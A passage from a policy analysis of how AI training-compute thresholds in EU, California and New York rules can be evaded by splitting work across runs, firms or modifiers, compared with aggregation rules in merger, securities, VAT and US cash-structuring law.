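Erben and colleagues also want computation to count unless a rule excludes it, but their starting point is narrower than the Commission's. They would count computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. Under their test for doubtful techniques, computation counts if it updates those parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

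AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second question matters. Choosing each move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. A rule that counted only the training would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count the self-play, because the games were useful mainly to the version of the program that played them.

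They would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse to train other models. The private data in the third case would therefore add nothing, and the student's total would stay at 8 × 10²⁴, compared with 1.2 × 10²⁵ under the guidelines. They argue that such data resembles data written by people, and that an auditor would struggle to work out which model produced it. They also want to treat a company that generates its own data the same as one that buys it. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts.

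The Commission's compromise follows the preamble more closely, but its rule on private data applies no matter who generated the data, so a provider that buys such data has to count computation it may know nothing about. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a public dataset that drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that hadn't disclosed their compute. The computation behind a private dataset made the same way would be very hard to count.

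The experts were also more lenient about reused weights in mixtures of experts. They would count only the largest of the combined models, so a mixture of ten existing models of 10²⁵ operations each would count as 10²⁵ rather than 10²⁶. They warned that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, though they had seen no evidence of this. The Commission's rule prevents this by adding the training compute behind all the reused weights. It may also overstate what the combined model can do, because combining models usually improves them by less than the added compute suggests.

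Erben and colleagues proposed that developers report both a hardware estimate and a parameter estimate of total compute. The regulator would then compare the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) with the threshold. For the 40-day run above, the geometric mean of 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 7.8 × 10²⁴ is about 9.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. An annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower at 9.1 × 10²⁴. Averaging prevents a developer from choosing the more convenient formula, but it still favours the developer in a case like this. Requiring both figures may be more useful than averaging them, because a large difference gives the regulator a reason to check the declared total.

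Erben and colleagues' last rule would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asked about them. If a model used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and 19% of them went to such techniques, the tracked part would be 9.7 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. They considered errors of this size acceptable because compute thresholds typically differ by factors of ten, and because they wanted the threshold to pick out roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This makes sense if the threshold is only a first filter, but it is less satisfactory when a developer plans a run to finish just under the threshold, since the developer decides which techniques to describe as minor.

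Erben and colleagues acknowledged that every definition encourages designs that comply technically while defeating its purpose. Developers can learn from detailed rules exactly which computation does not count. The Commission tried to limit this problem by saying that its list of exclusions may change and by keeping the general rule that computation counts if it contributes to capabilities.

### California's single sentence

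The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards good outputs.

This is enough to deal with successive runs. Four runs of 9 × 10²⁵ on the same weights would total 3.6 × 10²⁶, above the state's threshold of 10²⁶. The law also covers a developer that has started training and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold, so one that planned all four runs would be covered from the first.

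The sentence doesn't mention merging, synthetic data or distillation, and the definition gives no formula or margin of error. It lists what the count must include without saying that the list is complete, so California could argue that generating private training data is part of the computing power used to train a model. A developer could reply that the legislature listed only later training. Merged weights could also count as a modification of an earlier model, but it is unclear whether the second model's training would then be included. The sentence also doesn't specify whether to judge a series of small modifications separately or together, which matters if each is too small to be material.

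The table shows how much compute each set of rules would attribute to the model in the four cases, leaving aside California's higher threshold:

| Case | EU guidelines | Experts' proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four runs of 9 × 10²⁴ on the same weights | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Two merged models of 8 × 10²⁴ with no shared training | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Unclear |
| Student of 8 × 10²⁴; private, reusable data costing 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | Unclear |
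| The same student with public data | 8 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | Unclear |
| One estimate of 9.5 × 10²⁴ | Accepted if accurate to within 30% | A second estimate needed, then the mean of the two | No rule |

California's Department of Technology can recommend updates to the law's definitions, but the legislature would have to adopt them, as Gluck explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

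### New York's repealed distillation clause

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered some distilled models as well as the large models they came from. According to the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a model was a frontier model if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A model distilled from one of these was also a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The bill defined distillation as supervised training that uses a larger model, or its outputs, to produce a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

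The bill imposed duties only on large developers, which had to have spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Its distillation clause would therefore have mostly affected companies that distilled their own large models, a case that the EU guidelines leave unclear. A company that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model, and had trained no other frontier models, would have had no duties.

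Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million. At that price, training a student with 8 × 10²⁴ operations would cost $5.6 million, so New York's clause would cover it if its parent was a frontier model. They also cite an estimate that the price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year, so a year later the same training run would cost about $4.1 million and fall below the clause's threshold. A dollar limit would therefore have exempted larger and larger students without any change in the law.

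The clause had other weaknesses. Its compute cost included the final training run but not the generation of the student's data. The parent also had to qualify through its own 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could have distilled a large model into a medium one, and the medium one into a small one, without the clause covering the small one. Developers could also have disputed whether a student's capabilities were similar to its parent's. Even so, the clause took the parent's size into account without requiring anyone to decide how much of the parent's compute to attribute to the student.

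The distillation clause was law for only about three months. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed the amendments, which were meant to align the law with California's. The official text from the New York State Senate repeals the entire original article and replaces it. The new definition of a frontier model, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, uses California's sentence about later training and has no clause on distillation.

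The amendments also replaced the $100 million spending test for large developers with one based on annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. When the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, a student model trained only on its parent's outputs will probably count as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking power under the law and could explain how developers should count synthetic data. Restoring the distillation clause would be harder, because the legislature has removed it from the definition.

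## Splitting a business across several companies

The rules for counting training compute mostly deal with work done by or for one developer. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can also divide the work among several companies, each of which reports only its own part. Registering another company is cheap, so lawmakers in many fields have had to decide when to count separate people or companies as one. American merger law does this for companies that share a controller, and American securities law does it for shareholders who agree to act together. British tax law goes further and lets officials combine businesses that are legally separate but run as one. The AI laws use parts of merger law's control test but have little that resembles the securities or tax rules.

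### Control: the ultimate parent in merger law

The duty to notify a large American merger falls on a "person", which can be much bigger than one company. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rules define a person as an ultimate parent together with everything it controls, directly or indirectly. A parent controls a corporation if it holds at least 50% of the voting shares or has a contractual power to appoint at least half of the directors. It controls a partnership if it has a right to at least half of the partnership's profits, or of its assets if it closes.

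In one official example, a corporation owns 100%, 75%, 50% and 30% of four other companies. It forms one person with the first three but not with the fourth. If two companies each own half of a joint venture, the venture belongs to both persons. Extra layers of ownership don't help a buyer either. In another example, an investor has half the profits of two partnerships, each of which has a third of the profits of another partnership. The investor controls that partnership too, although only a third of its profits reach the investor.

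Control determines who counts as the buyer, but a buyer can also divide one purchase into several. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* sets the main notification threshold at $133.9 million for 2026, up from $50 million originally. Suppose a company buys factories worth $80 million in March and signs a letter of intent in June to buy another $80 million of factories from the same seller. Neither deal reaches the threshold, but together they total $160 million, so the companies must report the second deal if they also meet the tests for their own size. Under the rule text in LegalFix's *Aggregation of voting securities, assets and non-corporate interests*, an earlier purchase counts only if it was made in the previous 180 days, the buyer still holds the assets, and the purchase did not have to be reported.

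The answer is different for shares and for whole companies:

| Bought earlier from the same seller | Buying now | Added together? |
|---|---|---|
| Factories or other assets | More assets | Yes, within 180 days |
| A minority of a company's shares | More shares in that company | Yes, however long ago |
| A whole company | Another whole company | Usually not |

In 2021 a lawyer asked the FTC whether purchases of whole companies had a cooling-off period like the 180 days for assets. Shaffer (2021), a member of the FTC's staff, replied that earlier purchases of companies don't count unless the parties negotiated them together or structured them to avoid filing, and a separate anti-avoidance rule forbids such structuring. The result therefore depends partly on legal form, since two factories sold as assets in the same spring count together but may not if the seller instead sells two subsidiaries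 that each own one.

The control test works worst for investment funds. When a fund has many investors, often nobody is entitled to half of its profits or assets, so the fund is its own ultimate parent even if its manager runs a dozen others. The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2020) gives the example of three funds under one manager that each buy 2% of a company for $40 million. At the original $50 million threshold, none would have to file, although together they would hold 6% of the company, worth $120 million. FTC staff said in a session on the proposal that when shares go to several funds in this way, "sometimes, we don't get a filing at all."

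The agency proposed to count such funds, which it calls associates, as one person. Since 2011 it had required a fund that files to disclose some of its associates' holdings, but those holdings did not count towards the threshold. The change would also have reduced paperwork in some cases. Three associated funds that each spent $200 million on the same company had to make three filings and pay $125,000 for each. Under the proposal, their manager would have made one filing. No final rule adopting the change had been found by early December 2026.

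The harm from the gap is uncertain. Between 2001 and 2017, the antitrust agencies received 1,804 notifications of stakes of 10% or less and challenged none, which is why the same proposal would have exempted many small stakes. A manager who uses several funds to build a large stake is a more serious concern.

Another weakness is that the rules add a buyer's purchases together only when they come from the same seller. In a statement published alongside the proposal, one of the commissioners warned about roll-ups, in which a buyer acquires many small companies and combines them into a large one. If each company has a different owner, the buyer may never have to report any of the deals.

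### Concerted action: shareholders who form a group

Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of voting shares in an American listed company must disclose it, so that other investors know when someone may be seeking influence or control. Four funds could each buy 4% to stay below that threshold. Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act therefore treats people who act together to acquire, hold or sell a company's shares as a single person. If the four funds have agreed to act together, they are a group with 16% and must report it. This applies even if they have no common owner, and nobody has to prove that they meant to avoid disclosure.

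Shareholders can form a group without buying more shares. In GAF Corp. v. Milstein (1971), four members of a family had together received just over 10% of a company's preferred shares in a merger, when the reporting threshold was 10%. The company alleged that they later agreed to seek control of it. A federal appeals court held that such an agreement would trigger the duty to report even if the family never bought another share.

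The agreement is hard to prove. It can be informal, and a court can infer it from meetings, messages and the timing of purchases. But investors who read the same news often buy the same shares without any agreement. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the rule, said in 2023 that shareholders who merely exchange views about a company do not form a group. If they did, ordinary conversations between investors would become legally risky.

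A dispute over the railway company CSX shows how long it can take to establish that separate investors acted as a group. In 2008 a federal judge found that two hedge funds had formed a group by February 2007, about ten months before they disclosed one. The judge forbade further violations but concluded that the law did not allow the court to stop the funds from voting shares they already had, and they won seats on CSX's board. In 2011, three years after the vote, an appeals court sent the case back because the judge's findings about the group's purpose were not precise enough.

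### Economic reality: separated businesses and VAT

A business in the United Kingdom must register for value added tax (VAT) once its taxable sales in 12 months pass a threshold, which the government raised to £90,000 in April 2024. Suppose a couple run a guest house with sales of £100,000. If they registered and kept their prices the same, they would owe up to £16,667 of that in VAT, minus the VAT on their own purchases. They might instead declare two businesses, one selling £65,000 of rooms and the other £35,000 of breakfasts.

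Tax officials know this arrangement well. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, uses a bed and breakfast in which one person supplies the bed and another the breakfast as an example of artificial separation in its own guidance. Under the Value Added Tax Act 1994, it can direct that the two count as one taxable person. To decide whether a separation is artificial, it considers how closely financial, economic and organisational links bind the businesses together:

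- **Financial links** include one business supporting the other with money, or both sharing an interest in the proceeds.
- **Economic links** include serving the same customers or pursuing the same commercial aim.
- **Organisational links** include shared managers, staff, premises or equipment.

The guest house has all three. Its guests buy both the room and the breakfast, the couple share the income, and the kitchen is in the same building. Neither has to control the other, and they need not have agreed to avoid tax. Until 1997, HMRC's predecessor, HM Customs and Excise, had to show that avoiding registration was one of the main reasons for the separation. Parliament dropped that condition, so officials can now focus on how the business works rather than why its owners split it.

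The test gives officials a lot of discretion. The statute does not say how much weight each link carries, and a tribunal can overturn a direction only if HMRC could not reasonably have been satisfied that there were grounds for it. Couples who really do run two small businesses from one address therefore face some uncertainty.

A direction is also never retrospective, so the couple would start paying VAT from the date of the direction or later and would keep what they had saved until then. HMRC can claim earlier tax only by showing that there was one business all along, for example because the second one existed only on paper. In the builder's sum, F is close to zero for owners who keep proper separate accounts, so they risk little by splitting, even though they lose the advantage once HMRC notices them.

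### Affiliates in SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) classifies a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company counts as an affiliate if control links it to the developer, either directly or through intermediate companies.

A laboratory that earns $30 million a year is therefore large if its parent earns $2 billion, and one that earns $300 million is large if a sister company earns the same. A corporate group cannot avoid the duties of a large developer by moving sales into another subsidiary. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report for each new frontier model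 and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

Unlike merger law, SB 53 sets no ownership percentage for control. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* interprets affiliates as "potentially including major investors". Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue has a 30% shareholder that earns $100 billion. Under the merger test, the two are separate unless the shareholder can appoint half of the board. Under a test of practical influence, a 30% shareholder with vetoes over the budget might count as controlling the start-up, which would then be classed as large. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (lead writer Scott Singer) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

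A start-up could also have raised billions from many investors, none of whom controls it, and have almost nothing to sell yet. It would not count as large, however much it spent on training. The legislature accepted some risk of this kind. It wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

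SB 53's compute test does not mention affiliates. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations of computing power. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and gives the weights to a sister company, which trains the model further with another 6 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which should make it a frontier model, since the count includes both the original run and later training. But neither company has used 10²⁶ operations itself, so the definition, read literally, makes neither of them a frontier developer. Their combined revenue is then irrelevant, because only a frontier developer can be a large frontier developer.

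California could argue that the parent company used all the computing power through its subsidiaries, or that one sister company was working for the other. It could also argue that the second company, by further training a "preceding foundation model", takes on the compute of the original run. That reading would close the gap, but it would also turn a small firm that spent an afternoon fine-tuning someone else's frontier model into a frontier developer. The words about the person's own use of computing power seem designed to prevent that. The words "together with its affiliates" would have covered the sister companies directly, but the legislature put them only in the revenue test.

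### Commissioned models and consortia in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its duties on a model's provider, which is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if company A has company B develop a model on its behalf and then releases it, A is the provider. If a consortium has its members or others develop a model for it, the guidelines usually treat the consortium's coordinator as the provider, though it may be the consortium itself, depending on the facts.

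This is a strong rule for the compute threshold. Development on the provider's behalf belongs to the same model's lifecycle, so a provider that hired ten contractors to each do a tenth of the training would have to count all of it, even if the contractors were not affiliates of the provider or of each other.

When a business is split across several companies, responsibility may fall on the wrong one. Suppose company A has few staff and a turnover of €20 million, while company B is a large laboratory with a turnover of €10 billion. The maximum fine depends on turnover, so it would be €15 million for A and €300 million for B. It is unclear whether the Commission could base A's fine on the turnover of a parent company, and if B is an independent contractor, it is not A's parent. A might also lack the engineers to evaluate a model that B built.

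B can't always avoid responsibility this way. If B develops its own model and first supplies it to A in the EU, B has placed the model on the market and is the provider. Who counts as the provider therefore depends largely on whether A ordered the model or bought one that B would have made anyway, and a contract could describe the same work either way.

The guidelines also cover splits across the EU's border. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and a customer builds it into a product sold inside the EU, the developer is normally still the provider. The developer can avoid this role by clearly excluding the EU market, but the customer who brings the model in then becomes the provider.

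### The one-third rule

A downstream modifier is a company that trains someone else's model further without acting on the original provider's behalf. The European Commission regards a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of this is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission did not want every modifier to become a provider, because most modifications are small.

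The Commission chose a fraction because the same change takes more computation in a bigger model. Training on the same extra text takes ten times as many operations for a model with ten times as many parameters, so a fixed limit would have been stricter for people who modify large models.

A modifier that doesn't know the original's compute and can't estimate it uses a fallback value:

| Original model | Compute known or estimated | Compute unknown and impossible to estimate |
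|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | A third of the original's compute | A third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Other general-purpose model | A third of the original's compute | A third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² |

Someone who becomes the provider of an ordinary model in this way has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to carry it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how so large a change would affect the risks.

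### A chain of three modifiers

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and releases its weights. A third of that is 10²⁵. Three unrelated firms, here called Ash, Birch and Cedar, then modify the model in turn, and each uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations:

| Firm | Model's total before | Model's total after | Share of the first model | Share of the model received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
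| Ash | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 30% |
| Birch | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 23% |
| Cedar | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 19% |

None of the firms uses more than one-third of the original training compute, so none becomes a provider under the Commission's indicative criterion. Together they have added 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, or 90% of the original training compute. A single firm that made the same change in one step would have been far above the limit and would have had to notify the Commission.

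One part of the guidelines does add the steps together. A model built on existing weights inherits the training compute behind them, so Cedar's version has a cumulative total of 5.7 × 10²⁵. But that total describes the model, and a separate one-third rule determines whether a modifier is responsible for it. That rule compares one modification with one original and does not require Cedar to include what Ash and Birch did. The first developer remains the provider of the model it released, but nobody has to assess the one Cedar produced.

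The guidelines also do not specify whether "the original model" for Birch and Cedar is the first model or the one each firm received. If it is the one received, the allowance grows at every step. Each firm could add just under a third of the compute used so far, so eight firms could bring the total to nearly ten times that of the first model. If the original is always the first model, eight firms could bring the total to about 3.7 times.

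If the first developer keeps its compute secret and the firms cannot estimate it, the limit falls to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each firm's 9 × 10²⁴ is well above that, so all three become providers. For a model with systemic risk trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, this fallback is always stricter than a limit based on the true figure. That is a sensible precaution, but it gives a modifier a reason to find an estimate, preferably a high one. Ash stays within the one-third limit only if the original model took at least 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. If an estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ has a 30% margin of error, the true figure could be as low as 2.1 × 10²⁵, which would make Ash a provider.

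A shorter chain can matter when the first model is just below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If training it took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and an unrelated firm adds 2.9 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.19 × 10²⁵. The model is now over the threshold, but the first developer didn't do the extra training, and the second firm used less than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

One-third is only an indication, so the Commission could argue that Cedar had made a significant change with less. It could also find that a supposed modifier was acting for the original provider, in which case all the work would count as the provider's own. Control of the weights is an important sign, so a developer that lets customers fine-tune a model through its own service, without handing over the weights, may be the one modifying it. The Commission also said in 2025 that few modifications then passed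 one-third, and that it might change its approach as modifiers used more compute.

### Cooperation without common control

Ash, Birch and Cedar might never have heard of each other, or they might have planned the whole chain over dinner. The one-third rule gives the same answer in both cases. The older tests from merger, securities and tax law would separate them, as well as some arrangements in between:

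| Arrangement | Control | Concerted action | Economic links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister companies train one model in turn | Joined | Joined if they agreed to | Joined |
| Independent firms agree to train one model in turn | Separate | Joined | Joined if they share money, staff or customers |
| A laboratory owns 30% of a start-up and lends it staff and chips | Separate at a 50% test | Joined only if they agreed to train the model together | Probably joined |
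| Strangers each modify openly released weights | Separate | Separate | Separate |

A control test would easily cover the sister companies, because ownership is on record and a regulator doesn't have to prove intent. It would not cover independent firms, however closely they worked together. Lowering the ownership percentage that counts as control would catch more of these firms, but it would also group some competitors together. For example, a cloud company may hold large stakes in two rival laboratories, and it would make little sense to treat the rivals as one developer because they share an investor.

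The shareholder rule is the best model for independent firms that share a plan. A version for AI would treat firms that agree to train a model together as one developer and compare their combined compute with the threshold. Proving an agreement might be easier than in the CSX case, because two funds can buy shares in the same company without communicating, but Birch can't continue Ash's training without Ash's weights. If Ash has not published them, there must have been a transfer, and probably a contract and a payment. A regulator would still need the power to demand records of these.

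The EU's consortium rule already covers some businesses split across several companies. One advantage is that it makes a single party, the coordinator, responsible, whereas a group of shareholders may have to decide among themselves who files. However, the rule applies when a consortium has a model developed for it and places that model on the market. Three firms that pass weights along a chain, with no coordinator and no joint release, could say that they are only successive modifiers. Under a group test, their treatment would depend on whether they had agreed on the chain in advance, whatever they called themselves.

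It would also catch honest cooperation. Universities and small companies sometimes pool their computers to train an open model that none of them could afford alone. If the pooled total crosses the threshold, there is a good argument for regulating the model like any other of that size, but giving every member the full duties of a large laboratory would be harsh. A coordinator rule handles this better than a rule that treats all members alike.

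The VAT test would be most useful for the laboratory and its 30%-owned start-up. The two may have no agreement to train a particular model, and the start-up may have no majority owner, but it uses the laboratory's engineers and chips and perhaps sells to the same customers. Officials could look at those links together, as HMRC does with the guest house. But competing AI developers also rent the same data centres, buy the same chips and have some of the same investors, so shared equipment and finance would be weaker evidence of a single business than they are for a guest house. A regulator would have to rely more on things that competitors don't share, such as unpublished model weights, training data and research staff.

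Timing would be a bigger problem for an AI regulator than for a tax authority. HMRC can accept losing some VAT before it issues a direction, because the combined business pays from then on. An AI regulator that treated two firms as one after they had published a model could order them to assess it but could not get the weights back. To be of much use, such a power would have to apply during training, and the regulator would have to know about the training by then.

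None of the three tests covers strangers who build on openly released weights, and it is hard to see how a test based on relationships between companies could, since Ash and Cedar are connected only by the model. A rule for this case would have to follow the model and set a limit on the total compute behind its weights, or on all the training added since the last assessment. The last firm in the chain would then have duties because of work that others had done. Cedar could at least tell whether it was over the limit if each firm had to pass on a record of the compute used so far, but the guidelines don't require modifiers below the one-third threshold to keep such a record.

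## Splitting payments or computing work across accounts, and how it is detected

Rules for adding up training runs or companies work only if somebody notices that the parts belong together. For cash, American law gives much of this job to banks, which must report large transactions and tell the government when a customer appears to be splitting one. Researchers have proposed a similar role for cloud companies, which rent out the chips that many developers use to train AI models.

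### The $10,000 report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the US Treasury require reports of cash transactions. The Treasury set the reporting threshold at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO. When a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank must send a currency transaction report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The report gives the customer's name, address and taxpayer number. Casinos and money-transfer businesses must also file these reports.

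In 1987 the Treasury added an aggregation rule to deal with customers who split their deposits. The current version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* section, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must include transactions at all its American branches and count money received over a weekend towards the next business day. Some banks that GAO interviewed found the rule unclear.

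The aggregation rule covers only one bank and one day, so a customer can avoid it by splitting cash across days or banks. Suspicious activity reports address this gap. GAO explains that banks must generally file one when they identify a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. Splitting cash to avoid a currency report is one reason for suspicion. Banks must therefore judge what a customer is doing, whereas for a currency report they only need to add up the cash.

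Splitting can also be a crime. Some federal appeals courts had treated it as legal avoidance until Congress created the offence of structuring in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to anyone who structures a transaction for the purpose of evading the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The definition of structuring in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General definitions* covers cash in any amount, at one or more banks, on one or more days. Spreading transactions across days or banks can therefore still be an offence, but the prosecutor has to prove that the purpose was to evade the report.

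### Nine thousand dollars a day

Suppose a café owner sells a boat for $45,000 in cash and takes the money to the bank. Whether the bank files a currency report depends on how the owner divides it:

| Deposits | Currency report? |
|---|---|
| $45,000 on Monday | Yes |
| $9,000 at each of two branches of one bank on Monday | Yes, for $18,000, if the bank knows they are by or for the same person |
| $9,000 on Saturday and $9,000 on Monday at one bank | Yes, because both count as Monday's, again if the bank knows |
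| $9,000 at each of two banks on Monday | No |
| $9,000 a day at one bank from Monday to Friday | No |

In the last case, the bank receives $45,000 without filing a currency report. However, five deposits just below the $10,000 threshold are a familiar warning sign, and the bank will probably have to file a suspicious activity report. If the owner divided the money to avoid the currency report, making the deposits was also a crime, even though selling a boat for cash is legal.

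Another café might take in $9,000 a day. Its deposits would look the same but be legal. A bank that has served a café for years can probably tell whether it is splitting its deposits, but an investigator with only a list of deposits cannot.

### A gambling debt in Reno

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno, Nevada. A week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) recounts, a casino official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without reporting it. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought several cheques, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank.

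Ratzlaf admitted splitting the money to avoid the banks' reports. But the law at the time punished only people who broke it "willfully", and he argued that he could not be convicted unless he knew structuring was illegal. The government replied that ordinary people do not structure cash innocently, so intending to avoid a report was enough to prove wrongdoing.

The Court sided with Ratzlaf by five votes to four. The majority thought people might split cash for reasons that were not obviously wicked. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the chance of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars or inform a former spouse. The majority also recalled an old stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more, which a person could lawfully avoid by writing two cheques for $10. Congress could punish structuring even by people who did not know it was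 illegal, but the majority did not think Congress had done so.

After the decision, prosecutors across the country had to drop many pending cases because investigators had rarely collected evidence of what suspects knew about the law, and people already convicted began to challenge their convictions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. Congress responded within nine months by removing the word "willfully" from the offence. Since September 1994, prosecutors have had to prove only that defendants meant to avoid the report, not that they knew this was illegal.

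### Seizures from people with lawful money

Under civil forfeiture, the government can take property that it connects with an offence without convicting the owner. The IRS used this power against people it suspected of structuring. In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reviewed a sample of these cases and found that the IRS had enforced structuring laws mainly against people whose money came from legal sources (*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*).

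Investigators could determine the source of the money in 278 of the sampled cases, and it was legal in 91% of them, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. Most of the owners ran cash-heavy businesses such as restaurants and petrol stations. Techdirt's *Investigation Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals* puts the total seized at more than $17 million. In about a third of cases, the owners offered an explanation, such as personal safety or an insurance requirement, but the inspector general found no sign that the IRS had checked any of these explanations, the ABA Banking Journal reported.

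The sample covers only cases that the IRS chose to pursue, so it does not show that 91% of all structuring involves lawful money. A drug dealer may hide the pattern better than a restaurant owner who has no other crime to conceal. But a pattern of deposits was too little evidence to justify taking someone's savings.

In October 2014, before the review, the IRS decided to seize lawfully earned money for structuring alone only in exceptional circumstances and with a senior official's approval, according to TaxCure. In March 2015 the attorney general told prosecutors who had not brought criminal charges to show probable cause of some other federal crime before seizing structured money. The RESPECT Act, a bill to write such limits into law, was reintroduced in Congress in April 2017 (Money Laundering News, 2017), and Congress adopted a version of it in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. Structuring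 lawful money is still an offence, but the IRS can now seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner was hiding another crime.

### Twenty-one million reports a year

About 335,000 banks and other businesses send reports under the Act. In the 2025 fiscal year they filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). GAO found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the currency transaction reports filed between 2014 and 2023.

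Inflation is one reason banks file so many currency reports. If the reporting threshold had kept pace with prices, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014. New York's repealed $5 million limit for distilled AI models would have become looser over time, because the same amount of computing would have cost less.

In 2025, 11.7% of the IRS's new criminal investigations began with a report under the Act. Of those, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a currency report. Suspicious activity reports therefore started roughly 10% of all new investigations and currency reports roughly 1%, even though banks filed more than four times as many currency reports.

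Currency reports are more useful once a case is open. About two-thirds of the IRS's new investigations in 2025 had a main suspect who appeared in one. The median amount in the reports that investigators used was only a little over $12,000, according to the IRS, so a much higher threshold would eliminate many of them. It would also make splitting easier. A Senate bill would raise the threshold to $30,000, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). The café owner could then divide the $45,000 into two deposits instead of five, which would look much less suspicious.

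The threshold was still $10,000 in June 2026, when the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained that FinCEN had left it out of a proposed reform. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on an increase and might take into account how long a bank has known its customer (PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026)). Considering the length of the relationship would spare the established café while banks kept a close watch on new accounts.

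The Treasury can also lower the threshold where it suspects evasion. Certain money-transfer businesses in Texas and New Mexico now have to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*). A customer there would have to split $45,000 into at least 46 payments to stay below the threshold.

### Why the bank has to report

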